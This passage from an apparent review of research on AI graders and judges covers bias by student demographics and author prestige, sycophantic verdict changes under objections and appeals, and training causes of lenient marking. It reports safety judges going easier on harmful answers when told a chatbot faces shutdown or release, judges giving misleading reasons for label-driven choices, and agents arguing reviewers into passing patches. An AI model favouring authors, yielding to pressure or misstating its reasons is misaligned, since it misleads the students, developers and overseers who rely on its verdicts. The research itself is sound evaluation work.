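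The researchers asked the models for feedback that would "best address the student's needs", so some of these changes may follow their instructions. A teacher might reasonably use shorter sentences with a student who has trouble reading, but giving a Black student fewer corrections than a white student who wrote the same essay is harder to justify. The experiment measured only the wording of comments, so it can't show whether the models also judged the essays differently.

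Stereotypes about each group of students explain these results better than sycophancy does. The models were curt with low-achieving students and enthusiastic with unmotivated ones, though both groups presumably want encouragement equally. Tan told The Hechinger Report that the models "are picking up on the biases that humans exhibit". Human teachers sometimes soften their criticism of students from certain backgrounds, perhaps because they don't want to seem unfair or discouraging.

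There is less evidence about marks. A review, *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (2025), describes an experiment by Warr in which ChatGPT 3.5 scored identical writing samples paired with different student profiles. The scores changed with the student's race, social class and type of school. That model is several generations old, so its scores are a poor guide to how current models would mark.

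A model might also react to a background that nobody has mentioned. In *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias* (2025), GPT-4o guessed from essays whether English was the writer's first language. When it gave a definite answer, it was right 75% to 87% of the time. For some sets of essays, its scoring errors for non-native writers were larger when it had identified them correctly. But the study did not keep the work fixed, and the writers who were easiest to identify probably also wrote differently, which could have caused the larger errors.

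### Names and reputations

Researchers have also changed the stated author of scientific papers. In *Prestige over merit* (2025), model reviewers recommended rejecting the same manuscripts about 25% less often when they could see who had written them. They recommended rejection more often for authors from less prestigious institutions than for those from prestigious ones, even though they gave both groups' papers nearly the same quality scores. The graders that named an error and passed the work anyway showed a similar mismatch between assessment and verdict.

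Other experiments had similar results. In *Justice in Judgment*, Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues (2026) varied authors' affiliation, gender, seniority and publication history, and found a strong bias toward highly ranked institutions. In *Robustness and authorship bias of large language models in scientific abstracts scoring*, Sajeva and Merialdo (2026) attached invented CVs or the names of famous researchers to abstracts, and found that the models' scores changed systematically.

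Every author wants their paper accepted, so a grader trying to please authors would help them all. A grader that helps only those from famous universities is responding to reputation, and may be giving them the benefit of the doubt. A reviewer who finds an unexplained step might assume that a well-known researcher has worked it out, but not assume the same of an unknown one. Testing this directly would require comparing papers with and without gaps, which none of these studies did.

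A bare name has a much smaller effect on recent models. In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon to rate the writing in four documents from 0 to 10. Only the filename changed, and it named a person, a chatbot or no author. Each model rated each combination of document and filename 152 times. The average effects were mostly between 0.1 and 0.2 points.

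Some documents showed larger effects than these averages. Gemini gave files from "Chen" 0.05 points less than files from "Sergey" on average, but 0.24 more for an answer to an economics exam question and 0.35 less for a book extract. An experimenter who used only one of these two documents would have found a clear bias for or against Chen. The fixed-work test therefore needs many pieces of work, each marked many times.

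### When there is nobody to please

Labels can change a grader's verdicts even when it assesses only the output of other models and sends its verdicts to a program. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had ten models rate sets of story ingredients on a scale from 1 to 7. Each set contained 20 one-sentence descriptions of characters, events, settings or styles, which a model had picked from a shared list of 200. Since the models wrote none of the sentences, a judge could not recognise its own style.

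The researchers then told the judge that a set was "your own selection" or came from "another language model", sometimes falsely:

| Who made the selection | Average score with the "own" label | Average score with the "other" label |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

The label changed the score by about 0.4 points, while the true source made almost no difference. All ten judges gave higher scores to selections labeled as their own.

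Work can also be judged more favorably when a label credits it to a human. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), 14 models compared literary passages and chose the AI-written one 25.8 percentage points more often when a false label credited it to a human than when the label was correct. *The Silent Judge* (2025) also found that judges preferred answers labeled "human" to those labeled "LLM", and ranked answers of unknown origin last. The judges attributed these choices to qualities such as clarity and completeness, so a reader of their explanations would not know the label had mattered.

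A judge may also become more lenient when its verdict has consequences for the author. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) asked three open models to label chatbot answers as safe or unsafe. Some instructions added that the chatbot would be retrained or permanently shut down if scores were low. Others said that it would be released to millions of users if scores were high.

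The effects were clearest on 150 subtly harmful answers. All three judges labelled fewer of them unsafe under each of the three warnings, by 2.3 to 9.8 percentage points. The largest drop, from 33.1% to 23.3%, occurred when a version of DeepSeek-R1 was told that high scores would lead to the chatbot's release. Gupta and colleagues had expected this warning to make judges stricter, because more people would see a harmful answer. But a higher score helps the chatbot under all three warnings, so the results are consistent with judges favouring it.

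The effect was less consistent on openly harmful answers, where two of the nine comparisons went slightly the other way. In most cases the judges also mislabelled fewer safe answers as unsafe, so part of the change was a general shift toward "safe" that sometimes made them more accurate. A keyword search of DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning in 4,560 judgments found no mention of the consequences, so a reader would probably not have noticed their influence.

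Most of these results are more accurately described as favouritism or bias than as "sycophancy toward the author", because the judge responds to who the author is or what will happen to it. The chatbot in Gupta and colleagues' experiment had not expressed a wish, and nobody in Chae and colleagues' experiment stood to gain from a high score. "Sycophancy" fits the kindness notes much better, since the author was also the requester and had made their wishes clear. A student who disputes a mark gives an even stronger cue about what they want.

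The phrase also cannot explain generosity that appears before the grader learns anything about the person, as when judges passed flawed university proofs. Even in *The Memory Trap*, Sonnet 4.6 missed about three-quarters as many mathematical errors without a kindness note as with one, so the notes account for only about a quarter of the errors it missed when it had a note. Some of the misses without a note could still reflect sycophancy, because the user had said that the work was their own.

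A grader that learned in training to please people might give higher marks even when the request mentions nobody. The fixed-work test can't detect this, because the marks would be equally high in every condition.

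## How a student's claims and objections move the verdict

A student's comments on the work can also change the verdict. The student may mention an answer before the grader replies, or dispute the mark afterwards. A good grader should sometimes revise its verdict in response, so a revision is not in itself a fault.

### Justified changes and giving way

Suppose a grader gives no marks to the answer "The speeds are the same because of energy" in the water-slide question. The student replies that the grader overlooked a second page, where the answer explains that energy is conserved because the slides have no friction. If the page does contain this explanation, the grader should raise the mark. If the student only insists that the answer deserves more, the grader has no new evidence and should keep the mark.

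An appeal is harder to judge when the student uses it to explain what they meant by "energy". The explanation may be excellent, but it shows what the student can say after reading the criticism. A tutor should welcome it, while an exam grader that raises the mark because of it is again giving credit for reasoning missing from the submitted answer.

Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, measure good and bad changes separately. A model shows "unsupported yielding" when it drops a correct answer after an objection with no new information, and "rational updating" when it corrects a wrong answer after seeing relevant evidence. For a grader, this gives two simple rates:

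- **Right-to-wrong rate:** the share of right verdicts that become wrong after an objection.
- **Wrong-to-right rate:** the share of wrong verdicts that become right after an objection.

Suppose students contest 100 verdicts, of which 80 are right. The grader abandons 16 of the 80 right verdicts and corrects 10 of the 20 wrong ones. Its right-to-wrong rate is 20% and its wrong-to-right rate is 50%, so it corrects errors much more readily than it abandons sound verdicts. Yet its accuracy falls from 80% to 74%, because it had more right verdicts to lose. The change in accuracy is:

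(share wrong × wrong-to-right rate) − (share right × right-to-wrong rate) = 0.2 × 0.5 − 0.8 × 0.2 = −0.06

Some researchers divide both counts by the total number of objections instead. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) defines "regressive" and "progressive" sycophancy roughly this way. Here the figures would be 16% and 10%, which show the loss of accuracy but not how selective the grader was.

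A model may also change its answer because someone asked again. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) therefore replayed each conversation without the objection and subtracted the changes that still occurred. On the longer arithmetic problems, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed up to 26% of its answers without any objection.

Developers need to measure both how often a model gives up correct answers and how often it makes justified corrections, because lowering one rate can lower the other. When Ma and colleagues trained the small model Llama 3.1 8B to keep its correct answers on a fact-checking test, it gave them up 33 percentage points less often, but it also made justified corrections 49 to 54 points less often.

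### A hint before the answer

In *Check My Work?*, Arvin (2025) tested what happens when a student mentions an answer while asking a question. Five OpenAI models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a 57-subject test. In some versions the student asked whether a particular option was right, and in others the student said they were deciding between two.

The smallest model, GPT-4.1 nano, got 68% of the questions right without a hint. Its accuracy rose by up to 14.7 points when the student mentioned the right answer and fell by up to 15 when the student mentioned only wrong ones. On one question, it initially gave the correct option, B, a probability of 63.7%. When the student asked whether the answer was C, B fell to 1% and C rose to 98.9%.

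Hints swayed the larger models less. The gap between the most helpful and most harmful hints was about 30 points for GPT-4.1 nano but 8 for GPT-4o. GPT-4.1 switched to an option the student had mentioned in 6.2% of cases, more often than the older GPT-4o, which did so in 4.4%. Arvin points out that this tendency favours students who already know the answer, while students with a misconception are more likely to have it confirmed.

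These models date from 2024 and 2025, and they had to reply with a single letter, which left no room to work through the question. They were also answering questions rather than marking work. But *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) tested 14 judges from the same period and found that persuasive wording in wrong mathematics solutions could raise the scores given by all of them.

### The same argument as an objection or an alternative

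A grader hearing an appeal has to compare its own verdict with the student's. In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) tested whether the way two positions are presented affects which one a model chooses. They had eight models answer 300 questions from each of five multiple-choice tests, covering common sense, logic, medicine and academic subjects, with written reasoning. For each model, they then picked questions on which another model had given a different answer. The original model was right in about half of these cases, and the other model was right in the rest.

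The first model then saw the other's reasoning either in a user's follow-up to its own answer or in a new prompt that showed both answers, where it had to choose the more accurate one. On average, the models accepted the other answer 56.1% of the time as a follow-up and 43.6% of the time side by side. The difference was largest for Llama 3.3 70B (86.0% and 56.5%). For GPT-4.1, the figures were 36.2% and 26.5%. Only GPT-4o mini accepted the other answer more often side by side (46.1%) than as a follow-up (37.6%).

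Kim and Khashabi also varied how the user objected. These are the averages for the eight models:

| How the other answer appeared | Right to wrong | Wrong to right |
|---|---|---|
| Side by side with the model's own answer | 31.1% | 55.7% |
| Objection with full reasoning | 45.2% | 66.4% |
| Objection with half the reasoning removed | 34.3% | 51.9% |
| Formal objection with only an answer | 16.4% | 31.7% |
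| "Are you sure? I think the answer is C." | 42.5% | 64.5% |
| Casual remark about where the reasoning went wrong | 38.1% | 58.8% |
| "The answer should be C." | 75.7% | 92.9% |

Detailed but wrong reasoning led the models to abandon a right answer 45.2% of the time, compared with 16.4% for a formal objection that gave only an answer. But the models also responded to the quality of the arguments. In 319 of these disputes, another model scored the original reasoning and the objection out of 25. When a model abandoned its answer, the objection scored 0.9 points higher on average, and when it kept its answer, the original reasoning scored 2.6 points higher.

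The most persuasive objection, "The answer should be C," contained no reasoning. Kim and Khashabi attribute its success to its casual, assertive tone. But the formal objections also asked the model to assess what it had received and consider its earlier analysis, which the casual ones did not, so that request may matter as much as the tone. "Should be" can also read as an instruction.

Every form of objection corrected more errors than it caused, but only because half of the models' initial answers were wrong. A grader whose first verdicts are more accurate must be more selective about changing them. An objection with full reasoning would raise accuracy from 50% to about 61%. If 80% of the initial answers had been right, and the rates of correcting wrong answers and overturning right ones had stayed the same, accuracy would have fallen to about 57%. Judging the answers side by side would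 have reduced it from 80% to about 66%.

### What newer models do

Newer models rarely give in to a user on questions they can easily check. In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) asked eight recent models each question neutrally, then had a user push a particular answer three times. With extended reasoning turned off, the models ended up adopting a wrong answer in 1.3% of conversations about easily checked facts and 29.7% of those about logic puzzles where they had to combine at least four clues to disprove the user's answer.

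Most of these concessions came from models that could not solve the puzzle. Models conceded in 3.5% of conversations about puzzles they could reliably solve, and in 35.5% of those about puzzles they could not. At maximum reasoning, neither Claude Sonnet 5 nor GPT-5.6 Luna adopted the user's wrong answer in any of nearly 1,200 conversations about reasoning problems.

Emotional appeals and bad arguments worked slightly less well than simply repeating the answer. In 84% of the conversations that ended with the model agreeing, it first conceded right after the first push.

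This suggests that a model grading an exam will usually defend a correct verdict if it can solve the question itself, but may follow the student if it can't. An essay mark is harder to check. The models endorsed the user's choice in 77.0% of conversations about personal decisions, which have no correct answer, though an essay grader can at least check the mark against a rubric.

Huang and Zhang show that models can change their answers for different reasons. On arithmetic problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 often redid the calculation when challenged. It showed numerical working in 15% of replies when no one objected, but in 70% to 91% under four of the six polite objections. Most of those replies ended with the right answer. Haiku 4.5 usually changed its answer without showing new working. When a user stated an opposing opinion, Haiku abandoned right answers more often than wrong ones.

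The wording of the objection also affects models differently. On moral questions, GPT-5 mini changed its verdict 38 points more often when a user stated the opposite view fairly confidently, but only 5 points more often when a user mildly questioned its answer. For Haiku 4.5, the increase was 13 points with the confident objection and 22 with the mild one. Neither objection moved Claude Opus 5. A developer who tests a grader only with "Are you sure?" could therefore miss that it gives in more often to confident disagreement.

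Asking a model to reconsider is also an unreliable way to correct it. In *Not One Belief* (2026), empty challenges led models to abandon correct answers, but neither challenging the models nor repeating the question corrected wrong ones.

### Nine judges under pressure

*Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, tested models' verdicts rather than their answers to questions. Nine models judged whether chatbot replies were safe, whether text was toxic, whether a person or an AI had written a text, and whether replies to political questions hedged or refused. In 14 tasks across six datasets, they gave yes-or-no verdicts and ratings from 1 to 5. A rating generally had to move by at least two points to count as a change.

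The researchers first made changes that should not matter, such as repeating the request, adding a random string to the prompt or swapping the order of two arguments. On average, each judge changed between 2% and 9% of its verdicts. The researchers then argued against each verdict for up to ten turns. Some objections only expressed doubt, while others offered an argument, cited an expert or claimed that three reviewers disagreed with the verdict. In the hardest test, another model wrote a new argument after each of the judge's replies.

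| Judge | Changed after a random string | Changed after objections (average of six kinds) |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.1 Reasoning | 11.8% | 19% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.9% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8.8% | 21% |
| GPT-5.2 | 7.0% | 30% |
| Grok-4.1 | 4.9% | 35% |
| GPT-5.4 | 4.1% | 41% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.4% | 49% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.7% | 49% |
| GPT-5 | 6.6% | 58% |

Claude Opus 4.6 was the most consistent judge when nobody objected, but it changed about half its verdicts under pressure. So a school that has a model mark the same essays twice and gets the same marks learns little about how the model will handle appeals. The three most resistant judges were also the only ones with reasoning turned on, which fits the puzzle results. They also differ from the rest in other ways, so reasoning may not explain their resistance, but Grok-4.1 changed far fewer verdicts with reasoning on than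 with it off.

The judges' resistance also depended on the task. This table shows the average share of yes-or-no verdicts that changed:

| What the judges assessed (dataset) | Mild doubt | Three reviewers disagree | A model that adapts its argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic text (ToxiGen) | 19% | 25% | 69% |
| Safety of replies (WildGuard) | 28% | 29% | 70% |
| Safety of replies (AEGIS) | 33% | 31% | 79% |
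| Harmful replies (HH-RLHF) | 19% | 44% | 74% |
| Hedging on politics (Paired Prompts) | 12% | 54% | 64% |
| Refusals on politics (Paired Prompts) | 27% | 69% | 68% |
| AI or human writing (MAGE) | 41% | 71% | 77% |

The last column overstates what one persuading model can do, because it counts a verdict as changed if any of three models succeeded. With a single model, about half the verdicts had changed by the tenth turn. The researchers also chose mostly borderline items. On an ordinary sample from WildGuard, mild doubt changed 20% of verdicts instead of 28%, though the adaptive models still changed 70%. People did not take the same test, so it is unclear whether human judges would do better.

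On the five datasets with known answers, 56% to 63% of the changes under most kinds of objection went from right to wrong, and 70% did with the adaptive models. Arguing with the judges therefore made them less accurate overall, but this does not prove that they gave up right verdicts more readily than wrong ones. The paper gives an invented example of a judge that starts with three of five verdicts right and then reverses all five. It has changed right and wrong verdicts at the same rate, yet 60% of its changes are errors.

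Ratings changed more slowly than yes-or-no verdicts. After one expression of doubt, 14% of verdicts had changed but only 0.5% of ratings. When the user kept claiming that three reviewers disagreed, 43.5% of verdicts and 39.6% of ratings had changed after ten turns. Part of the early difference comes from the two-point threshold for counting a rating as changed, but ratings also drifted over several turns, so a student who keeps arguing may gain marks gradually.

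### Grade appeals

Peer review provides a closer test of an appeal. In *When AI reviews science*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5.1 score 100 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference. The models then received confident replies that disputed their criticisms but offered no new evidence. Scores rose for 81% of the papers and fell for none, with an average increase of 0.53 points out of 10. If the models were merely inconsistent, some scores would have fallen too. *ReviewerToo* (2025) also found that AI reviewers did worse after authors replied, possibly because the reviewers deferred to them too much.

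Human reviewers at the same conference seem less responsive to empty replies. *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (2025) reports that scores tended to rise after clarifications backed by evidence, while vague or defensive replies had little effect. Researchers with stronger papers may have had more evidence to offer, so the replies may not have caused the whole increase.

Students dispute marks that seem too low but rarely report ones that are too high, so a grader that gives in easily will raise the average mark without correcting the marks that were too high. The extra marks will go to students who argue, whether or not their work is better.

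It is safer to judge a student's appeal in a new session than in the original chat. Kim and Khashabi recommend starting a new session and presenting the dispute as an evaluation. Another reason to do so is that Grok's and GPT's standards drifted away from those of human experts when the models marked work from a graduate software engineering course in one continuing conversation (Zhou, Wang and Li, 2026, *Impacts of Histories and Models on LLM Grading*).

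*Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) describes a similar problem in exams that students took by chat. The grader, GPT-5.2, updated its assessment after every turn. When another model later graded the complete transcripts, the two grades matched exactly in only 35% of cases. A further check with GPT-5.2 traced the difference to the turn-by-turn method rather than the choice of model. The original grader seems to have awarded the top grade too easily because it gave too much credit for points students made only after detailed follow-up questions. A student who supplies the missing step during an appeal could benefit in the same way.

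It may help to leave the first grader's explanation out of the new session as well. Huang and Zhang found that Sonnet 4.6 was less likely to drop a wrong answer when challenged if its earlier reply contained a full calculation with a planted error than if it contained only the wrong value. A flawed justification for a mark could similarly make a grader less likely to change the mark.

A school could also have the model re-mark the disputed answer in two separate sessions, one with the student's objection and one without. If the mark rises only with the objection, a teacher can check whether the objection points to something in the answer. If it rises both times, the original mark was probably too low, or the model is inconsistent.

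### Agents that answer their reviewer

A coding agent can also dispute a review for as long as the system allows. In *Jagged Judges*, repeating the same mild objection had little effect after the second turn, but the adaptive models kept changing more verdicts through all ten turns. A developer who lets an agent argue until its patch passes gives it many chances to find an argument that works.

Using the same model as agent and reviewer may make this worse for some models, but not all. Claude Opus 4.6 changed 70% of verdicts when arguing with itself and 47% when arguing with other companies' models. Grok-4.1 Reasoning showed the opposite pattern, changing 19% when arguing with itself and 36% when arguing with other companies' models.

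An agent that says it has fixed a bug can supply a test, and the reviewer can run the test without weighing how confident the agent sounds. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) takes a similar approach with a judge that hears from both a programmer model and a critic. It instructs the judge to treat the programmer's defence as potentially biased and to trace the code with the disputed input.

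The same instructions require a specific input that produces a wrong result before the judge can mark the code incorrect. This protects good code from vague complaints, but it puts the burden of proof on the critic, so the code gets the benefit of the doubt if neither the critic nor the judge can find a failing input.

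## Why graders are generous: training to please, fluent writing and undetected errors

Authors can raise a mark by arguing with the grader, but many graders are generous before any argument begins. The most common explanation is that developers train models to please people. Good writing may also mislead graders, or they may miss the errors. Models may also prefer text written by models.

### What each cause predicts

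| Possible cause | What should happen if it is at work |
|---|---|
| Training to please | Training that makes a model more agreeable also makes it mark more generously, even when the work is anonymous |
| Fluent writing | Rewriting an answer without changing its content changes the mark |
| Undetected errors | A correct solution to compare with the work brings the grader's marks into line with the experts' |
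| Preference for model-written text | The grader overmarks work by models more than equally good work by people |

These causes can act together. Suppose a proof makes a false claim in confident textbook prose, and the grader marks the proof wrong only after seeing a correct solution. The grader evidently missed the error at first, perhaps because the prose was so fluent.

### How preferred answers can teach agreement

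Developers usually train a chatbot in stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict text. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate example answers. In preference training, it learns from pairs of answers in which a person or another model has picked the better one. Many researchers blame preference training for sycophancy, because people may pick answers that agree with them.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this would happen. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a common form of preference training. It uses a reward model, which learns to score answers so that the scores predict people's choices. In the usual formula, the chance that someone prefers answer A to answer B depends on the difference between their rewards:

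P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Suppose 73% of people prefer an answer that agrees with a user's false belief over one that corrects it. The agreeing answer then has a reward 1 point higher, since 1/(1 + e⁻¹) = 0.73.

Developers then train the chatbot to produce answers with high rewards. In the idealised version that Shapira and colleagues analyse, the new probability of each answer is proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β measures how strongly training favours high rewards. If the model originally agreed with the false belief 20% of the time, the odds of agreement were 0.25. With a reward gap of 1 in favour of agreement and β = 1, training multiplies those odds by about 2.72, so the model agrees 40% of the time. With β = 2, it agrees 65% of the time. But a model that originally agreed only 1% of the time would reach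 just 2.7% with β = 1, so a model that rarely agreed before training has some protection.

This result does not always follow when people prefer agreement in most comparisons, because the reward also reflects how strong each preference is. If people slightly prefer the agreeing answer in nine comparisons and overwhelmingly prefer the correction in a tenth, the correction can still get the higher average reward.

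To find out how often real reward models favour agreement, the researchers added a user's wrong belief to factual questions. For each question they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. Choosing the highest-scoring of several answers made a chatbot more sycophantic on those questions and less sycophantic on the rest.

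Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that preference training produces more sycophancy when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, because that person may hold the mistaken belief in the prompt. A student who rates a chatbot's comments on their own essay would be in this position.

### How strongly people prefer agreement

People's actual choices favour agreement only weakly. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three public datasets in which people had chosen between answers. A model rated how far each answer validated the user's claim, and the researchers compared the preferred answer with the alternative:

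| Dataset | Preferred answer was more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

The preference for agreement was often strongest where agreement was appropriate. When users made valid claims about their own actions or work, people chose the more agreeable answer 15.1 percentage points more often than the less agreeable one in HH-RLHF, and 11.5 points more often in Chatbot Arena. When nobody could verify the claim, the gaps were 8.6 and 7.9 points, but in Community Alignment people chose the less agreeable answer slightly more often. A model trained on such choices could learn to praise good work, or more broadly to praise whatever the user has made.

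Developers can also use a model to pick the better answers, and its instructions may accidentally encourage agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose 20 values that seemed likely to do this, such as supportiveness and social harmony, and had Claude Opus write a scoring rubric for each. The rubric for social harmony rewarded answers that avoided contentious corrections even when the user was wrong. They then trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, to score well on these rubrics. It agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of tests, compared with 36.9% when trained on rubrics that emphasised the opposite values. The effect was modest even though the values were chosen to produce it, and rubrics for randomly chosen values increased inappropriate agreement in some cases and reduced it in others.

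### When sycophancy appears in training

Much of a model's sycophancy may exist before preference training starts. *Don't Blame The Preferences* measured sycophancy at each training stage for three small open models whose developers publish a version from every stage. After supervised fine-tuning, the models' scores were already at least 92% of what they were after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

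People's preferences may still have had an indirect influence, because many of the example answers used in fine-tuning were written by other models that had been through preference training.

Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, reached a very different conclusion about one of the same models, OLMo 3 7B. They asked it 1,000 multiple-choice questions that it could answer correctly, then objected to its answers in 11 ways. The model abandoned its correct answer 12% of the time before preference training and 32% of the time afterwards.

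The two studies used different tests, which may explain the disagreement. *Don't Blame The Preferences* put four increasingly forceful objections to the model's answers on mathematics and medicine, and the rate at which the model gave in rose only from 60.5% to 63.8%. A model that already gives in so often under heavy pressure has less room to get worse. For another model, Tülu 3, both studies found that preference training slightly reduced how often it gave in.

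Blank and colleagues traced OLMo's increase mainly to how its developers made their preference pairs. In nearly half of the pairs, the preferred answer came from a large model, Qwen3-32B, and the rejected one from a tiny model, Qwen3-0.6B. The large model gave in to objections 22.5 times as often as the tiny one. When the researchers trained OLMo on only this kind of pair, it gave in 35% of the time, compared with 0.6% when they swapped the preferred and rejected answers.

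The pairs looked neutral. Only 11 conversations in the dataset had a user making a factual correction, and none showed a model sycophantically giving in. Removing up to 60,000 of the pairs that seemed most responsible had little effect. OLMo seems to have acquired the larger model's tendency from slight differences spread across the whole dataset.

These results also limit how far Shapira and colleagues' explanation applies. The preferred answers agreed with users slightly less often than the rejected ones (5.9% versus 6.4%), which suggests that the pairs did not reward agreement directly. When only one answer in a pair endorsed a user's false premise, that answer was preferred 10.6% of the time. A tendency to agree may still grow during training in the way Shapira and colleagues describe, but that does not explain what happened to OLMo.

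These four studies measured whether models accepted users' claims, agreed with their opinions or gave in to objections. None tested grading, so linking their results to generous marking requires further evidence.

### Do agreeable models mark generously?

Wu and Henriksson (2026) ran the closest test, in *Persona Matters*, by changing models' dispositions directly. They recorded a model's internal activity while it followed instructions to display a trait, such as being evil, and again while it followed instructions to display the opposite. The difference between the average activity in the two cases gave a direction, or vector, for the trait. Steering a model means adding this vector to its activity as it works, which pushes it toward the trait, or subtracting it, which pushes the model toward the opposite.

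Three models marked 4,500 simulated student answers in English and science, with and without steering. Steering toward "good" or "optimistic" raised marks, and steering toward "evil" or "impolite" lowered them. In two Qwen models, steering changed the average mark by no more than 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, but in gpt-oss-20b, steering away from "evil" raised the average from 0.525 to about 0.76.

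A friendlier disposition can therefore make a grader more lenient, though the size of the effect varies widely between models. Steering changed the marks of all simulated student types by similar amounts, so it seems to have changed the grader's general standard. The experiment did not compare these marks with human ones or test whether ordinary preference training has the same effect.

Marks seem to depend on more than the grader's kindness. Steering gpt-oss-20b toward making up facts raised the average mark it gave by 0.142, while steering it toward being factual lowered the average by 0.101. Wu and Henriksson suggest that a grader with a weaker grasp of the facts may miss problems in the answers.

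One kind of sycophancy may not carry over to another. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) compared vectors for agreeing with users' false facts and for agreeing with their opinions. In a Gemma model, the two vectors pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of 0.84, where 1 means identical), and steering with either had a comparable effect on both kinds of sycophancy. In a Llama model, the similarity was −0.11. Steering with the opinion vector changed Llama's rate of agreement with opinions by 59 percentage points, while steering with the false-fact vector changed it by 19. If learning to accept false facts doesn't always make a model accept opinions, it may not make the model overmark anonymous proofs either.

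Essay marking also counts against training to please as a general explanation for generous grading. Most models in Sunkavalli's audit marked essays more harshly than people did, although all of them had presumably received some preference training. If that training made models generous to any author, it should have raised these marks too.

### The same answer in rougher words

Wording can change an essay's mark even when the grader is told to ignore it. For *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026) wrote good answers to 60 questions, 20 each in mathematics, programming and essay writing. They rewrote each answer in three ways, trying to keep the content the same. One version had grammatical errors, one was informal, and one used phrasing typical of people who learned English as a second language. An informal answer to an equation, for example, included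 the phrase "just divide by 2 and boom x = 4".

Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B marked every version from 1 to 10. Their instructions told them to judge only the content and not to penalise grammar, style or informal language. These are the average deductions for the essays:

| Change to the essay | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Informal language | 1.90 | 1.20 |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
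| Grammatical errors | 0.60 | 0.30 |

In mathematics and programming, the deductions were mostly close to zero. The only significant one was Qwen's 0.40 for non-native phrasing in mathematics. A grader can see that x = 4 is correct however the student phrases it, but it has to form an impression of an essay's argument, which the wording may influence.

This is good evidence that style affects essay marks, but it shows a penalty for rough writing rather than a bonus for polish. All the original answers were good, so the experiment could not show whether fluent prose hides errors. The mathematics results are weak evidence that style doesn't matter there, because both models gave nearly full marks to most of those answers. Some of the deductions might also have been fair, since it is hard to make an essay informal without affecting its quality, and people did not mark the rewritten versions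 separately.

Graders do not reward everything that makes an answer look thorough. In *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* (2025), most judges scored wordy answers slightly lower than clean ones. In QEDBench, the density of mathematical notation explained very little of the judges' scores. To test for generosity, researchers would need to polish the writing of flawed answers and have experts confirm that the flaws remained.

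### Marking proofs with and without help

For mathematical proofs, there is better evidence about what graders fail to see. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* used 435 proofs that three models had written for 145 competition problems. Experts marked the proofs from 0 to 7. Six models then marked them with a correct solution, a marking scheme, both, or neither. The table shows how far each model's average was above or below the experts':

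| Grader | Neither | Solution only | Marking scheme only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | +0.92 | +0.48 | −0.38 | −0.01 |
| GPT-5 | +1.03 | +0.80 | −0.18 | +0.30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +1.50 | +1.29 | +0.15 | +0.63 |
| o4-mini | +1.57 | +0.95 | +0.31 | +0.76 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | +2.58 | +2.45 | +0.42 | +0.73 |
| GPT-4o | +2.61 | +1.89 | +1.00 | +1.82 |

Without the solution and the marking scheme, every grader was too generous, mainly to bad proofs. On proofs worth 0 to 2 points, o3 gave an average of 1.7 points too many. On proofs worth 5 to 7, it gave 0.8 points fewer than it did with both the solution and the marking scheme. Part of its generosity was therefore central tendency, a bias toward middle scores that raises the average when most of the proofs are weak.

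Giving the graders a correct solution removed about half of o3's excess but hardly any of DeepSeek-R1's, which suggests that failing to see errors was not their only problem. The marking scheme helped much more, probably because it also shows how much each part of a proof is worth. One scheme, for a problem about the roots of a polynomial, limits a proof to 3 points if it stops after its second main step. A grader with only the solution can see that such a proof is unfinished but has to guess how many points to take off.

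The benefit also came partly from giving o3 the same criteria for what deserves credit as the experts used. When the researchers gave it a different marking scheme for the same problem, its marks became less accurate.

All six graders gave higher marks when they had the solution as well as the marking scheme. This made o3 more accurate, because the scheme alone had made it too harsh, but it made the four most generous graders less accurate. Ospanov and colleagues found that their weaker graders gave too much credit when they had both, but could not tell which of the two was responsible. The six graders' results suggest that it was the solution, which may supply the steps that a proof leaves out.

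ProofGrader, the best grader in the study, takes the median of five o3 marks and uses both kinds of help. It still marked some proofs too high and others too low. The researchers read 50 proofs on which at least two of the five marks differed from the experts' by two points or more. When ProofGrader was too generous, the proof typically followed the structure of the marking scheme or used sophisticated methods, but its central claims were false. The grader also treated fatal errors as small gaps in justification. These proofs may have misled it because they looked convincing, but the researchers did not test this by rewriting the proofs in plainer language.

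### Questions the judge cannot answer

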